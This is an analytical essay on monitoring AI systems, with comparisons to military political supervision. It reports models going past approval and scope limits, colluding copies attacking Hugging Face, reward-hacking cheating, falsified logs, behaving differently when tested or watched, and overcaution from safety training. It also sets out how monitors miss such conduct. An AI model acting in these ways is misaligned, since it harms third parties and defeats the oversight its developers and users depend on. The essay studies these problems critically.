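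OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests built to measure how much a model's written reasoning helps a monitor. In one kind of test, researchers added a hint to a task and checked whether a monitor could tell that the hint had changed the model's answer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor.

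Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, likewise found that several leading models wrote reasoning that a person could follow and contained the steps needed to reach the answer. They used an AI model as the judge and warn that their method doesn't test models that are trying to hide something.

### How much approval adds

One of OpenAI's experiments comes close to measuring the effect of prior approval. The company gave its models office work, such as email and online purchases. The instructions were ambiguous and the models had many chances to do harm, but each task could be completed safely. OpenAI then repeated the tasks with a rule telling the model when to stop and get the user's approval. The table shows how often a run had a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of private data.

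| Model | Without the approval rule | With the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The rule prevented more than half of the bad outcomes for the three older models but very few for Astra, which caused few even without the rule. Feaver's theory would predict this, since close supervision has less to prevent when the agent rarely departs from what the principal wants. But the delay while a machine waits for an answer is the same however reliable the machine is.

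An approval rule also depends on the machine obeying it. The same OpenAI document describes simulated hacking exercises in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but it sometimes went ahead after only an automatic reply. Explicit limits seem to have helped more. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra frequently considered that the exercise might be simulated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

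### Fewer people, after the fact

Inspection needs far fewer people than approval. The illustrative force makes 600 decisions an hour, or 14,400 a day, and needed 60 reviewers a day to approve each one in two minutes. Suppose 1 per cent of the decisions are bad, and a monitor flags 80 per cent of the bad ones and 2 per cent of the good ones. Inspectors then get about 400 alarms a day, of which 115 are genuine. Nine people could spend ten minutes on each alarm.

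But by then all 144 bad decisions have taken effect, and nobody notices 29 of them. This is tolerable for mistakes that can be reversed, such as sending fuel to the wrong depot, but not for a strike on the wrong building.

Quick inspection can still limit the damage from a repeating fault. A fault that spoils 5 per cent of the force's 600 decisions an hour produces 30 bad ones in that time. If inspectors stop the system within half an hour, 15 bad decisions get through, compared with 4,320 if they take six days.

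OpenAI has tried to shorten this delay by letting the monitor intervene. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods, which did things that tests before use had not caught. For example, it was told to report its results only on the company's internal chat, but it also published them on a public website. In some runs, each step looked acceptable, so a reviewer approving the steps one at a time might well have approved them all, but together they led to something no user would have agreed to.

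OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better and added a monitor that checks the whole run. If the monitor detects a possible problem, it can pause the work until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of them, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

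This arrangement keeps prior approval for suspicious cases and drops it for the rest. It gives the monitor more power than a Soviet deputy commander had after 1942, who could only report. An army could copy it, but false alarms would do more harm in battle than the delay an engineer faces when a session pauses, because a unit that halts under fire may lose the fight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

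OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators linked other OpenAI models to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well these models could break into software, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

The most independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 running copies of the models, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 copies joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Some had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

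Inspection had produced warnings well before the attack, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show.

| 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw a copy exchanging messages, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
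| 5 July | Another alarm, after a system failure | Staff took the affected system offline and made repairs; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing recorded as an alarm during the main attack | Tests continued |
| 19 July | An alarm about unusual activity | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. The second failure should worry an army more, because better monitors would not have corrected it. The on-call staff had traced the June alarm to the right test and still let the test run.

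In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that reading chains of thought offers little practical protection, because detecting misconduct in one record is very different from raising useful alarms across millions. The illustrative force's 285 false alarms a day show the difficulty. The attack is not a fair test of monitoring, however, because OpenAI was running these models without its automatic reviewer. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the reviewer would have flagged runs involved in the attack, though it is easier to show that a monitor would have caught a known attack than that it will catch a new one.

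OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work stops automatically if nobody resolves it. It also held back a large training run until new safety requirements were in place, and restarted it on 28 August. An army could adopt the 30-minute rule fairly easily, at least where its communications work. A pause of several weeks would be much harder, since the enemy would go on fighting. Officers who depended on a system in an offensive would also have a stronger reason to explain away an alarm than staff running a test.

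### A machine need not be afraid

Even if prior approval ended, close supervision would still do harm through fear and selection. An AI system has no family for the police to arrest, and nothing suggests that it dreads its monitor as officers dreaded the Special Section. In principle, an army could therefore record everything the system did without making it timid.

But developers correct machines by training them, and training can make a machine overcautious even without fear. OpenAI reports that Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions in a test of laboratory problems related to biological weapons. If its refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as correct, the score would be 54, so safety training may have suppressed as many as 16 right answers. OpenAI wants the model to refuse such questions, so the lower score is partly a success. An army would want to know whether the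 caution spreads to legitimate orders.

Making an AI system safer apparently need not make it less useful in ordinary use. OpenAI found that Astra refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol while handling harmful ones more safely. In simulated office work, Sol tried to get round a warning or a denial of access in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra in 19 per cent. But some of this persistence is close to what an army would call initiative, as when a supply column finds a bridge closed and looks for another crossing. Training an AI system to stop at barriers could make it give up in such cases too. The office tests do not measure that loss, because stopping was always the right answer.

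### Training that rewards looking compliant

A government that promotes officers for loyalty may get officers who are good at appearing loyal. Developers run a similar risk when they train a model against the misconduct their monitors flag.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 1,000 training runs, and a monitor flags 60 of them. If training removes nine-tenths of the misconduct the monitor can detect and leaves the rest alone, 6 detectable cases and 40 hidden ones remain. Flags fall by 90 per cent, but misconduct falls by only 54 per cent, and the monitor now detects 13 per cent of it instead of 60. The result could be better if the model learned to avoid misconduct in general, or worse if it learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

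Training can reward misconduct that nobody notices. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a review of the saved reasoning from a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during the run and that the training process had reinforced it. Nobody had previously searched the records for the right thing.

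OpenAI had Astra and Sol repeat 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to look for serious misconduct. The monitor flagged 73 cases for Sol and 34 for Astra, but it judged mainly by the chain of thought, and Astra's reveals less. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misconduct and only 37 per cent of Astra's, the two models misbehaved about equally often. This is unlikely, because Astra also had far fewer bad outcomes in the office tasks, where an unauthorised payment is visible whatever the model writes. Astra probably does behave better, but the number of flags alone is not enough to measure the difference.

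OpenAI tries to avoid teaching its models concealment by not penalising what they write in their reasoning, but that may not be enough. In one test, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra did not know about the monitor, but substantially fewer when it did, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught all the successful attacks.

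Testing a model before use has a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. In the repeated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, found such awareness in about half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. It therefore thinks that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are not substantial evidence either way. An army might learn most about its machines by using them, as the Soviet government had with its officers by 1942, but it would suffer the consequences of their mistakes in the meantime.

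### The price of readable reasoning

Keeping a model's reasoning readable has its own drawbacks. OpenAI's researchers found in December 2025 that a smaller model reasoning at length can nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. But the smaller model needs more computing and is slightly less capable, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The researchers trained each model only once, so they could not tell how much of the difference was due to chance, and they did not count the extra time.

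In battle, the time a model takes could matter more than the computing it uses. Suppose both models write 100 words a second, and the larger writes 500 words before it acts while the smaller writes 3,000. The smaller model takes 25 seconds longer. In those 25 seconds, a target whose value halves every minute loses a quarter of its value, while one whose value halves every 30 minutes loses about 1 per cent.

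Monitoring also takes computing power. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all of Astra's work that uses outside tools, "with significant compute cost", but the overview gives no figure. The Hugging Face investigation provides a rough idea of the cost of close inspection. Three investigators used about $400,000 of computing credits on some 1,300 records, and METR still had to leave much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents". An army could afford such an investigation after a disaster but could hardly afford one every day.

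A developer may also have to give up faster designs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that inspectors can see less of a model's reasoning when it works in internal numbers instead of words. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a design called a looped Transformer in Astra, and that the choice alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

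Astra's reasoning has become less useful to inspectors because it tends to be shorter and to leave out evidence that a monitor needs. Astra is also better at controlling how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described models' poor control as reassuring. When told to follow a rule for writing their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1.7 per cent of cases of similar length, Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent. OpenAI is investigating the increase and is fairly sure that the new design did not cause it.

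Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK institute estimated that Astra could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes without writing out any reasoning. The figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the trend is real, it suits missile-defence systems, which have only seconds to respond. But inspectors would then have no written reasoning to read and could judge a system only by its actions, in fighting too fast for anyone to approve those actions beforehand.

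### Identical soldiers, complete records

Testing can reveal more about AI systems than about soldiers, because copies of one system share their faults. An army can put one copy through a thousand versions of a battle and learn about every copy. But a fault the tests miss will appear in all of them at once. The copies that attacked Hugging Face also spread their behavior by sending one another discoveries and instructions, so an army would need to inspect messages between machines as well as each machine's own actions.

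An AI system's records can be much better than those of any human army. Nobody can establish what Vinogradov's commissar did on the Raate road, or how long any commander of 1940 waited for a signature. A machine's log could show each decision and its time to the second. Inspectors can also question the machine afterwards with its original reasoning still available to it, and OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that such follow-up questions revealed more.

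Complete records are still only a possibility. METR found that AI systems had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated, and its data missed some activity. In war, a drone's log may burn with the drone, and jamming may delay other logs until the battle is over. An army would have to store the logs where the AI systems could not change them, and copy them out whenever a link was available.

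The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the system it watches. OpenAI mostly used its own models to monitor its own models. In the example of the force that makes 144 bad decisions a day, the monitor missed 29. If it shared the misreading behind half of the bad decisions, it would miss all 72 of those and 14 of the others, for a total of 86. A friendly commissar might cover up bad decisions deliberately, but the monitor could miss them just because it, too, mistook a farm vehicle for a rocket launcher.

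A government could make its AI monitors more independent, as the Special Sections were, by buying them from a different developer than its fighting systems and having people check a random sample of the decisions that no monitor flagged. The monitors and fighting systems would then probably share fewer mistakes, but they may still share some if both developers train on much the same text and images.
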